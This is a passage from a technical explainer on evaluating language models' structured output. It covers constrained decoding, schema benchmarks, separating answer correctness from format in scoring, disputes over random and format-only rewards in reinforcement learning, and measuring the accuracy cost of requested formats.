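The actual 94% means the model failed repeatedly on particular schemas. An evaluator should therefore report the rate at the first attempt, the rate after retries, and the maximum number of attempts.

### Structured-output modes in current APIs

The largest providers now let developers send a schema as a separate setting in the API request. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide recommends this feature over JSON mode because it ensures that the output matches the schema, while JSON mode ensures only that the output is valid JSON. Google's *Structured outputs* documentation describes the same feature for Gemini, and *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announces that Google has extended JSON Schema support to all actively supported Gemini models. Anthropic's current Claude models have an equivalent mode.

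A response from one of these modes reflects the whole product, not just the model. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation describes software that restricts which tokens the model can produce and an extra system prompt that explains the format. OpenAI also trained its models for this purpose. Its 2024 announcement, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, reports that GPT-4o with the new mode scored 100% on complicated schemas, while an older GPT-4 model scored less than 40%. Both the model and the method changed, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

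The modes also have limits for grading. Anthropic's does not support minimum and maximum values, so a schema that defines a mark as a number between 1 and 5 returns an error, but listing the five allowed values works. A field that requests step-by-step reasoning may cause a refusal, and Anthropic advises developers to request a short explanation instead. Output can fail to match even a supported schema if the model refuses, reaches its token limit before finishing the object, or changes the capitalisation of a listed value.

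In *OpenAI structured outputs* (2024), Willison quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who described failures in these modes as "rarer but more catastrophic". A confused model can get stuck in a loop and keep printing technically valid output.

### How constrained decoding guarantees the format

Structured-output modes rely mainly on constrained decoding, which evaluators can also run themselves on open-weight models. The software first translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which text may follow which. Then, at each step, it works out which tokens the grammar allows next, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and picks one of the allowed tokens (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025, *JSONSchemaBench*).

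Let $y_{<t}$ be the tokens so far and $A_t$ the set of tokens that the grammar allows next. The model's own probability for a token $v$ is $P_w(v \mid x, y_{<t})$, and the software replaces it with

$$Q(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P_w(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{Z_t} & \text{if } v \in A_t \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad Z_t = \sum_{u \in A_t} P_w(u \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Dividing by $Z_t$, the total probability of the allowed tokens, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

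Suppose a model is about to start its response and only four tokens have a non-negligible probability. The grammar accepts a JSON object, which starts with a brace, or a list, which starts with a square bracket. The allowed tokens have total probability $Z_1 = 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04$.

| Token | Model's probability | Allowed | Probability after the constraint |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| This | 0.60 | No | 0 |
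| The | 0.36 | No | 0 |
| { | 0.03 | Yes | 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.75 |
| [ | 0.01 | Yes | 0.01 / 0.04 = 0.25 |

The model would have started with prose 96% of the time, but the constrained response always starts with a brace or a bracket. The last column would be the same if the model had given these two tokens probabilities of 0.000003 and 0.000001, because the division removes the information about how likely the model was to use the format. Even a model with random weights would produce text that fits the grammar, provided it finished before the token limit.

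Output from constrained decoding is therefore no evidence that a model can keep to a format by itself. To get that evidence, an evaluator has to run the model without the constraint, or record $Z_t$ at each step if the software exposes it. If $Z_t$ is near 1 at every step, the decoder had almost nothing to block.

In *SLOT*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured how much constrained decoding helps models follow a format. They gave models a text and a schema and tested them with and without the constraint. Qwen2.5 14B matched the schema in 0.0% of responses with a prompt alone and 99.4% with the constraint. Llama 3.3 70B went from 23.9% to 99.6%. Qwen may still have been able to write the objects without the constraint, because the entire response had to be valid JSON. For example, putting the object in a code block every time would have made every response fail.

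The constraint can also affect the content. Sampling only from the model's well-formed responses, in their original proportions, would divide each response's probability by the same number, $P_w(F \mid x)$. Constrained decoding instead divides it by the product of that response's $Z_t$ values, which varies between responses. It therefore favours responses that pass through points where the grammar blocked most of what the model was likely to write.

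### Schemas that constrained decoding cannot handle

The guarantee applies only if the software can translate the schema correctly. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas, from short descriptions of software functions to configuration files with hundreds of fields. Lu, Li and colleagues assembled a larger set of about 40,000 in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*. Geng and colleagues distinguished schemas that a system accepts without an error from those for which it then produces a matching object. The table shows results for four of their ten collections.

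| Collection | Llama 3.2 1B, no constraint: matching output | Llama 3.2 1B with Guidance: matching output | OpenAI mode: schemas accepted | OpenAI mode: matching output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Function descriptions (GlaiveAI) | 90% | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65% | 86% | 30% | 29% |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38% | 69% | 13% | 12% |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13% | 41% | 9% | 9% |

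OpenAI's mode almost always worked when it accepted a schema, but it rejected most of the GitHub schemas. Its low figures are therefore evidence about the software, not the model's ability to write JSON. They also come from a different model, so they are not directly comparable with the Llama figures. Guidance, an open-source program for constrained decoding, did best on six of the eight collections tested. Geng and colleagues published the benchmark through the Guidance project, so this result deserves some caution.

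A program can accept a schema without enforcing all of it. Geng and colleagues also used an official suite of JSON Schema tests, which has 45 categories. XGrammar, another open-source program, allowed invalid output at least once in 38 of them, while Guidance did so in one.

Newer models made the comparison less favourable to constrained decoding. On the same 9,558 schemas, Lee and colleagues found that OpenAI's structured-output mode covered 50.2% with GPT-5 nano, and Google's covered 77.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without these modes, both models did better on their first attempt, at 86% and 91%. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* reports that validation usually adds one to three seconds per schema.

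Part of the gap comes from the kind of grammar these programs use. It can easily enforce a closing brace, but not a rule that one field must be present whenever another has a certain value. A validator can check such a rule once the object is complete. However, the comparison counts every schema equally, and developers who keep their schemas simple may rarely run into these limits.

### Five requests on the same tests

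*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) compared several kinds of request. The researchers gave 22 open-weight models 995 messages about office matters such as sick leave and equipment loans, and the models had to extract the details as JSON. GPT-4o had written the messages from known data, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each row of the table covers roughly 22,000 responses. The first and last columns of figures count responses, and the middle two count errors. One response can contain several errors.

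| Request | Entirely correct responses | Wrong values or extra fields | Missing fields or values | Failed responses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| JSON mode, no schema | 2,271 | 45,951 | 28,797 | 726 |
| Schema and example in the prompt | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
| JSON mode, schema and example in the prompt | 6,800 | 15,792 | 13,506 | 445 |
| Enforced schema, nothing about structure in the prompt | 6,129 | 28,903 | 1,242 | 135 |
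| Enforced schema, schema and example in the prompt | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |

Enforcing the schema on top of the full prompt cut failed responses from 1,597 to 18, but entirely correct responses also fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646. Most of the responses that the decoder repaired still had wrong values. Some of the extra wrong values come from responses that had failed without enforcement and so had no values to compare. But that can't explain drops like DeepSeek-R1 14B's, from 433 entirely correct responses with the prompt alone to 364 with enforcement.

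Describing the required structure in the prompt also helps when the software already enforces it. With a schema enforced, adding that schema and an example to the prompt raised the number of entirely correct responses from 6,129 to 7,646. Tenckhoff and colleagues always added the schema and example together, so the increase could be due to either.

Tenckhoff and colleagues attribute the high number of failures (1,597) mainly to the Phi-3 family, so it is not typical of all the models. The prompt without enforcement was the best choice for 11 of the 22 models. Their test was more lenient than the one in *SLOT* because their software extracted JSON from any surrounding text before comparing it.

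### Valid objects with wrong values

A model can comply with the requested format every time and still get the content wrong. *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026) describes this problem for electronic circuits that models write as structured data. Only three outputs from GPT-4o mini, or 2.0%, failed the schema test. One was a response in Spanish prose, and another contained a relay, which the schema did not allow. Constrained decoding would have prevented the word "relay", but it could not have supplied the circuit the user wanted. It also does not detect a missing connection to ground, which is a property of the whole circuit.

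Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured the gap between format and content for 21 models in April 2026. Each of the 5,000 main tests combined Wikipedia passages, a question and a schema, all in the prompt. The software did not enforce the schema, and the researchers turned reasoning off where they could. These are some of the results, with more weight on complicated schemas:

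| Model | Valid JSON that matches the schema | Correct values | Every field correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 48.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4% | 80.9% | 45.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.1% | 80.0% | 50.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8% | 69.3% | 37.6% |

These models write the format reliably from a prompt alone. This fits the high JSON compliance Parikh found, though Parikh's objects were much simpler. GPT-5.4's structure was almost perfect, but fewer than half of its objects had every value correct. Small error rates add up quickly across fields. If each of four values had an independent 82.5% chance of being correct, all four would be correct only $0.825^4 \approx 46\%$ of the time.

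The low figures partly reflect strict scoring. A value had to match the stored answer exactly, so "United States" was marked wrong where the answer was "American", and a list in a different order lost marks. One published schema includes a free-text "reasoning" field, where two good answers would rarely match word for word. Singh and colleagues also estimate that about 3% of the stored answers to the main tests had errors before their final corrections. They work for the company behind Interfaze-Beta, one of the models compared, which came fifth for correct values on these tests.

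Longer and messier sources widened the gap. On 115 tests with meeting transcripts, 86.9% of GPT-5.4's responses matched the schema, but only 18.0% of its values were correct. When Singh and colleagues had the provider enforce the schema on these tests, the share of matching responses rose by 9.6 points for each of two Gemini models and fell by 6.1 points for GPT-5.4. The share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. None of the three models matched the schema every time, so evaluators need to validate responses even when a provider promises a match. There do not seem to be comparable results yet for newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

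## Scoring the answer separately from its format

A model can return a correctly formatted object with wrong values, or give the right answer where the scoring program doesn't check. Many maths tests expect the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around it. If the program checks only the box, a response that ends "so the answer is 42" scores zero, even if 42 is correct.

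### The strict score

The strict score is the share of items that a model answers correctly and in the format the scoring program expects. The content score is the share it answers correctly, whatever the format. With $F$ for a response in the expected format and $C$ for a correct answer,

$$\text{strict score} = P(F \cap C) = P(F) \times P(C \mid F)$$

The first factor is the compliance rate, and the second is the accuracy among formatted answers. The content score also counts correct answers outside the format:

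$$\text{content score} = P(F)\,P(C \mid F) + P(\bar F)\,P(C \mid \bar F)$$

Suppose a model solves 260 of 400 maths problems, or 65%. It boxes 60% of its answers at first and 95% after some training, but its accuracy is 65% with or without the box.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Boxed answers | 240 | 380 |
| Correct and boxed | 156 | 247 |
| Correct but not boxed | 104 | 13 |
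| Strict score | 39% | 61.75% |
| Content score | 65% | 65% |

The strict score rises from 39% to about 62%, even though the model solves no new problems. Someone who saw only the strict score would think the training had taught the model a lot of mathematics.

The example assumes that unboxed answers are right as often as boxed ones, which may be false. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) describes a pilot with 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Before training, 54.8% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses contained an answer that Lyu's program could find, and 55.8% of those answers were correct. After training, the figures were 75.8% and 56.7%. Multiplying each pair gives overall scores of 30.6% and 43.0%, so nearly all of the 12.4-point gain came from giving a findable answer more often.

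Whether learning to finish a response counts as a gain in format is debatable. A response that breaks off before its conclusion contains no correct answer to extract, and a model that learns to finish has become more useful. The formula gives the same result for this case as for a missing box, so the evaluator has to read the responses that scored zero to tell the two apart.

### Finding the answer in the text

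An answer extractor is a program that picks the final answer out of a response so that another program can compare it with the answer key. It can make two kinds of error. Let $c$ be the true content score, $a$ the share of correct answers that earn credit, and $b$ the share of wrong or missing answers that earn credit by mistake. Then

$$\text{measured score} = a\,c + b\,(1 - c)$$

The strict extractor in the invented example has $a = 0.60$ and $b = 0$, which turns a content score of 65% into 39%. A lenient extractor with $a = 0.98$ and $b = 0.05$ would give 65.5%, because its errors nearly cancel. But for a model that solves only 10% of the problems, the same extractor would give 14.3%. Mistaken credit distorts the scores of weak models most, because they produce more wrong answers.

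Lenient extraction means searching for the answer in more places. Lyu's extractor for multiple-choice questions looks for a letter in a box, then after phrases such as "the answer is", then on a line of its own, and finally after "option" or "choice". It ignores a letter followed directly by another letter, so it does not read "the answer is Because" as B. In one set of 500 responses, the extractor found no answer in 56, but 43 of those gave the correct option in a form the rules did not cover, such as the whole option written out on its own line.

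Looser rules extract more answers, but some of those answers were never stated in the response. An earlier extractor of Lyu's accepted almost anything after "answer is" or an equals sign. It extracted an answer where none was stated in 10.0% of all the untrained model's responses and 4.2% of all the trained model's. With four options, a letter picked up by accident is right about a quarter of the time. The larger danger is that the extractor works better on one model than on the other. On another set of responses, the loose extractor found answers in 80.4% of the untrained model's output and 99.8% of the trained model's, and the measured gain was 14.2 points. With Lyu's stricter rules, the gain on the same responses was 3.8 points.

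Once the extractor has found an answer, symbolic matching can check whether it is equivalent to the key. A computer algebra program treats 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 as the same number, whereas a text comparison would accept only one of them. Symbolic matching can also accept too much. If a question asks for the value of 2^10, the response "2^10" would pass because it equals 1,024. Nor can symbolic matching correct a faulty key. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem about wind pressure on a sail whose key is 12.8. The exact answer is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.699. Of 128 responses sampled from an untrained model, 57.8% gave 12.7 or 12.70 and only 6.3% gave 12.8, so a strict comparison would reject the more accurate answer.

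A language model acting as judge can handle wordings that nobody wrote a rule for. Lyu had Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 read 2,720 responses, with Claude Opus 5.5 settling disagreements. Each judge received the question, the options and one response, but not the correct answer or the name of the model that wrote the response. Lyu told the judges to report which option the response chose and not to solve the question themselves. Withholding the correct answer is sensible because a judge given that answer may report that a response chose it when the response only mentioned it.

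The first two judges agreed on 98.2% of the responses. Where Lyu's extractor had found an answer, the judges found the same one 98.6% of the time. They found answers in about a tenth of the responses where the extractor had found none. High agreement between models from one company does not rule out shared mistakes. Lyu cites earlier research in which extractors based on language models made systematic errors, and acknowledges that no person read the responses.

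Reading by hand is slow, but a small sample is often enough. Before training, 160 of the 400 answers in the invented example had no box. If an evaluator read 50 of these at random and found 33 correct, the share correct among all 160 would be roughly 52% to 78%. The content score would then be between about 60% and 70%, clearly above the strict score of 39%. The evaluator should also read some responses that earned credit, to catch wrong answers that the extractor accepted.

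### Random rewards and a rising score

The most prominent dispute over formats and scores concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a model writes several responses to each problem, and a program gives each response a reward, usually 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the better-rewarded responses more likely. If the program accepts only boxed answers, a correct answer without a box gets 0, so the model learns to box its answers as well as to solve problems.

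In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with rewards given at random. Their main test was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from 2024. Random rewards raised its score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from random rewards.

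These figures come from the paper's February 2026 version. The first public figures were 15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for correct ones. They appeared in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* (2025), a newsletter article by one of the paper's co-authors. The gain from a format-only reward, which the model receives for writing a box whatever is in it, was 19.8 points in the newsletter and 16.4 in another early version, while Lyu cites 13.8.

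In the later figures, rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box produced a gain of 13.8 points, compared with 21.4 for random rewards. If the model had learned only to use the box from random rewards, rewarding the box directly should have worked at least as well, so format is probably not the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to a detail of the training algorithm that strengthens habits the model already has, in this case solving problems by writing computer code that it never runs.

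### The dispute over baselines

A gain also depends on the baseline, which is the model's score before reinforcement learning. In a May 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in seven reinforcement learning papers with scores from Qwen's official releases or from a standardised re-test that Prabhu had co-authored. The seven included *Spurious Rewards* and the study that trained a model on one example.

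In most of the papers, the reported baseline was much too low. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the random-reward paper reported about 49%, while the standardised re-test gave about 64%. In several cases, the trained model scored below the starting model's corrected baseline. Chandak and colleagues suggest causes including answer formats, weak answer extraction, unsuitable sampling temperatures and limits on response length. They argue that if better settings alone can produce the higher score, the training may mainly have taught the model to cope with the test's settings.

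One reader doubted the 64% because Qwen's report gives 55.4% for this model with four worked examples in the prompt. The authors replied that Qwen's figure was for the full MATH test set rather than the 500-problem subset, and that two other papers had measured 63.6% and 64.8% on the subset.

The reader's main objection was harder to answer. The essay compared one group's baseline with another's but did not run the better test on the trained models. That test might add 15 points to every score, before and after training, leaving the gains unchanged. The authors agreed that someone should re-test all the models the same way, but as far as they knew, the trained weights had not been released with the papers. They asked researchers to publish individual responses in future so that others could check the scoring. The reader concluded that the papers gave too little evidence for their claims,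 not that the claims were false.

Training with correct rewards raised the model's score by 29 points, from 49% to about 78%. If a better test added another 15 points, as it does for the untrained model, the trained model would score about 93%. That seems unlikely, because Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored only 83.2% in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025). If a better test did not raise the trained models' scores at all, the gains from training would shrink to about 6 points for random rewards and 14 for correct ones. The true gains are probably between those figures and the published ones.

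The difference between the gains from correct and random rewards does not depend on the baseline, because both gains are measured from the same baseline and it cancels out. *Spurious Rewards* found in its own test that correct rewards raised the score 7.7 points more than random ones. The version of the paper on the site of ICML, a machine-learning conference, recommends random-reward runs as a standard control. That seems right, because the control measures how much of a gain depends on rewarding correct answers, even when researchers disagree about the model's starting score.

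The low baselines don't look like isolated mistakes, since Wang and colleagues measured 51.0% for the same untrained model and Xin and colleagues measured 50.8%. One likely cause is the chat template, the fixed text that software wraps around each message. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the untrained model without a template and found that the trained models mostly just reached that same score. It attributes the score to memorised test problems rather than mathematical skill. The Spurious Rewards team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* (2025) also attributes the differing baselines to prompts, and reports that a meaningless prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points. The team says its findings hold across several prompts.

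Researchers still dispute whether random rewards help at all. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes experiments in which they gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm. *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) lists three competing explanations for the gains and concludes that the question is still open, partly because the studies differ in their prompts, training settings and models.

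### Rewarding only the format

Format-only rewards test more directly how much a model can gain by learning where to put its answer. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,209 problems and rewarded it whenever their program could extract an answer, even if the answer was wrong. They also counted the responses that contained a box. The last column of the table shows the score divided by the share of boxed responses. This is the accuracy among boxed answers if unboxed ones earned nothing.

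| Reward | MATH-500 score | Responses with a box | Implied accuracy among boxed answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (untrained) | 36.0% | 60% | 60% |
| Format only | 65.0% | 94% | 69% |
| Correct answer | 73.6% | 100% | 74% |

The format-only reward raised the score by 29 points. If accuracy among boxed answers had stayed at 60%, the extra boxes alone would have raised it by 20.4 points, to 56.4%. The rest of the gain may not reflect better mathematics either, because the newly boxed answers may have been more accurate than those the model boxed before. The calculation is approximate because some unboxed answers may have earned credit. Wang and colleagues used Qwen's own evaluation program, and Lyu notes that on multiple-choice tests this program also searches the text outside the box.

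Training with the format-only reward on a single problem, repeated to fill each batch, raised the score to 65.4%, about the same as training on 1,209 problems. This is what one would expect if the model was mainly learning a convention. Rewarding correct answers on that same problem gave a score 7.4 points higher with a similar share of boxed responses, so how often the model boxed its answers does not explain the difference.

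Xin and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved equally fast with either kind of reward for about the first 15 steps of training, which accounted for roughly 85% of the total improvement. After that, the model with the format-only reward barely improved, even after 100 steps. Lyu cites a similar observation by the Chinese company Xiaomi that its model mainly adapted to the answer extractor during the first steps of reinforcement learning.

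Their results for other models vary more. These are MATH-500 scores after training on a set of 17,000 problems.

| Model | Untrained | Format-only reward | Correct-answer reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.4% | 63.0% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 72.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 76.2% | 80.4% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (OctoThinker version) | 31.0% | 59.0% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 1.0% | 27.4% | 22.4% |
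| Mathstral 7B | 51.4% | 52.0% | 61.8% |

DeepSeek-Math-7B is the clearest case of a score understating a model's ability. The format-only reward carried no information about which answers were right, so it is very unlikely to have taught the model to solve a quarter of the test. The model's 1.0% score must therefore mostly reflect how it wrote its responses. Mathstral, by contrast, gained 10.4 points from the reward for correct answers but almost nothing from the format-only reward, perhaps because it already wrote its answers in the expected way.

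A format-only reward can also teach a model more than putting its answer in a box. Xin and colleagues' reward required an answer that a computer algebra program could parse, and responses became much less repetitive during the early training steps. A model that stops repeating itself may reach an answer before its length limit. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* therefore shows how well a model can do without learning which answers are correct, and this includes more than the effect of putting the answer in the right place.

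*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that random rewards produced only a marginal gain on a test too recent to have been in Qwen's training data. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The paper suggests that the model had learned a standard way to lay out its solutions, but other habits that any reward would strengthen could also explain the pattern.

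Other methods improve scores more than a format-only reward does, which is evidence that the gains do not come only from formatting. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewarded models for confidence, meaning how much they concentrated probability on a few tokens at each step. Across six models and five tests, the confidence reward scored higher than a format-only reward in 25 of 30 comparisons. On MATH-500, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76.2% before training, 77.4% after the format-only reward and 82.3% after the confidence reward.

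All six models had already been trained to follow instructions, so they had less to learn about formats than the base models in the other studies, which fits the small gains from the format-only reward. For four of the five tests, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained each model on the test questions themselves, though without the answers. The exception was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with separate training questions, where the confidence reward did best for only three of the six models. The study makes it unlikely that all such gains come from formatting, but it is weaker evidence that the models got better at new problems.

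### Testing the models again on equal terms

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) re-tested seven trained models with the same scoring program, the same family of prompts and 32 attempts per question. Across 14 comparisons, eight published scores were higher than the new ones, by up to 15.8 points, and six were lower, by up to 6.4 points. The largest difference was for Open-RS3-1.5B on AIME 2024, a 30-problem math competition, where the published score was 46.7% and the new one was 30.9%.

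A better test therefore shifts some scores more than others. But these 14 figures are for trained models only, so they do not show how much of each gain over the untrained model remains under the better test. They also reflect several causes, including different prompts, different averaging methods and, on small tests, chance variation of 3 to 5 points. Tu and colleagues conclude that the training works, but that researchers should treat claims of better reasoning as provisional until the trained and untrained models have had the same number of attempts at problems they cannot have memorised.

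Format is not always the main cause of a surprising score. *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a case where training seemed to make a model much worse. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scores 73.2% on GSM8K in its developers' report, but it scored 47.4% after reinforcement learning on a different set of maths problems. The developers had used boxed answers, whereas Shi and colleagues required the answer between tags. Before that training, the model scored 7.3 points lower with tags than with boxed answers, which accounts for about 28% of the gap. Most of the rest was a real decline on GSM8K after training on other problems. The effect of the tags also varied by model and test. For example, Qwen3-4B scored 7.3 points higher with them on a set of olympiad problems.

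The most thorough separation of answers from format so far is Lyu's, from October 2026. Lyu took models that other researchers had released before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and tested them on multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Each response was then scored by several extractors from public code and by Lyu's own, which accepts a stated answer in a box or in the text. Since the responses stay the same, any difference between the scores comes from the extractors. If $g_{\text{rep}}$ is the gain that a public extractor reports and $g_{\text{fix}}$ the gain according to Lyu's, then

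$$\text{format share} = \frac{g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}}{g_{\text{rep}}}$$

In one example, both the untrained and trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered a question about a runner's average speed. The untrained version ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained version put B in a box. An extractor that searches only for boxes credited only the trained version's answer. Across 500 school science questions, the measured gain from training depended almost entirely on the extractor.

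| Extractor | Where it searches | Gain from training (points) |
|---|---|---:|
| MATH and Open-Reasoner-Zero code | Last box only | +30.6 |
| Lyu's | Box, then stated answers in the text | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math code | Box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | A line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Lyu's figure is probably too high here, because the extractor missed 43 correct answers from the untrained model on this test. The judges read a sample of 80 questions and found the two models equally accurate, at 90.0% each.

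Across four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with Lyu's extractor. Format accounted for 82% of the gain measured with the public extractors, or 77% according to the judges. This share was still 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer, compared with 86% when it did not.

The result does not hold for every model. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a different method, the format share was only 2.1%, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The untrained version of that model already boxed nearly all its answers when asked, and the trained version rarely used boxes unless asked, so training had not moved the answers to where the extractors search. With only one such pair, Lyu cannot tell whether model size, the training method or the original model caused the difference.

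The 82% is also not a correction to any published result, because Lyu wrote the prompts and chose to apply box-first extractors to these multiple-choice tests. The researchers who released the four trained models had used a script based on Qwen's code, which also searches the text. Lyu did not repeat their evaluation, so it is still unknown how much of their published gain came from format.

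## Checking whether the requested format makes the answers worse

Asking a model for JSON may show that it can write JSON, but may also lower its score on the problems it solves inside the JSON. A test that requires structured output can therefore underestimate a model, just as a plain zero-shot test can. The format tax is the accuracy a model loses when it must answer in a set format instead of free text. Parikh found a narrower range of answers under JSON, which is a separate effect.

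### The dispute of 2024

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on a range of tasks, with answers in free text, JSON, XML and YAML. Scores on reasoning tasks generally fell as the format rules became stricter. On the word problems in GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 76.0% in free text, 74.7% when the prompt asked only for JSON, and 49.3% when it also specified the fields. But on classification tasks, JSON mode sometimes beat free text, perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

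Some of the losses had simple causes. On a task that asks for the last letter of each word in a list, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field every time, so it gave its answer before doing any reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% on GSM8K when the prompt specified the JSON fields, but about 60% of its JSON responses did not parse, which probably accounts for much of the drop. Parsing failures don't explain every loss, since Llama 3 8B lost about 38 points on the last-letter task even though only 0.15% of its JSON responses failed to parse.

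Kurt replied to Tam and colleagues in *Say What You Mean*, published in November 2024 on the blog of .txt, a company that specialises in structured generation. Kurt blamed the prompts and the parsing. One JSON-mode prompt for the last-letter task said that the model "must use the tool" but didn't describe a tool, mention JSON or name any fields. Tam and colleagues had also used Claude 3 Haiku to extract the answers from responses. On one set of recorded free-text responses, Kurt measured accuracy at 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with Claude and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns. With rewritten prompts, Llama 3 8B did slightly better with structured generation than without it on all three reasoning tasks: 78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%.

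The criticism of the prompts was fair, but the new tests partly measured something else. On the last-letter task, the 73% and 77% scores both came from a prompt that requested JSON, and the software enforced the format only for the 77%. That comparison shows how enforcement affects accuracy when the prompt already requests JSON, but not whether requesting JSON makes the answers worse. The 4-point difference is also small, at six of 150 questions.

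### Measuring the tax on paired items

To measure the tax, an evaluator gives a model the same items twice, once with a free-text prompt and once with a prompt that differs only in requesting the format. Suppose a model answers 200 maths problems both ways, with these invented results:

| | Right in JSON | Wrong in JSON | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right in free text | 130 | 24 | 154 |
| Wrong in free text | 10 | 36 | 46 |
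| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Accuracy is 77% in free text and 70% in JSON. The 166 problems with the same result in both formats cancel out, so the tax depends only on the other 34. Let $b$ be the number of problems the model gets right only in free text, $c$ the number it gets right only in JSON, and $n$ the total. Then

$$\text{format tax} = S_{\text{free}} - S_{\text{format}} = \frac{b - c}{n} = \frac{24 - 10}{200} = 7 \text{ points}$$

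This is an elicitation gap with the sign reversed, for an elicitation prompt that adds nothing except a format.

McNemar's test checks whether a split as uneven as 24 to 10 could easily be chance. If the format made no difference, each of the 34 problems would be as likely to land on one side as the other, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c} \approx 0.024$$

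so a split at least this uneven would occur about 2.4% of the time. An evaluator who treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of 200 problems would get a p-value of about 0.11 and might miss the effect. Pairing helps because a hard problem tends to be hard in both formats, and the paired test removes that shared variation. The size of the tax is still uncertain here, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 13 points.

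### The prompt costs more than the decoder

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), who also wrote *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, measured the harm from requesting a format separately from the harm from enforcing it. They tested six open-weight models and four models available only through an API, in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a typesetting language. The reasoning tasks were MATH-500, 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 500 logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). The formats were simple, with a place for the reasoning followed by a place for the answer.

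Lee and colleagues had each model answer in free text, then with a prompt that requested the format, and then with the same prompt plus constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the format. For the open-weight models, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. The request alone therefore accounted for about 70% of the loss. They also ran McNemar's test on 72 combinations of model, task and format. Of the 39 with a significant effect, 36 showed it with the request alone, and the other three showed it only when constrained decoding was added.

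The table gives averages across the three reasoning tasks and four formats. It also averages over three versions of the prompt, so its figures differ slightly from the 3.9 and 1.6.

| Model | Accuracy in free text | Change with the format requested (points) | Change with the format requested and enforced (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
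| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
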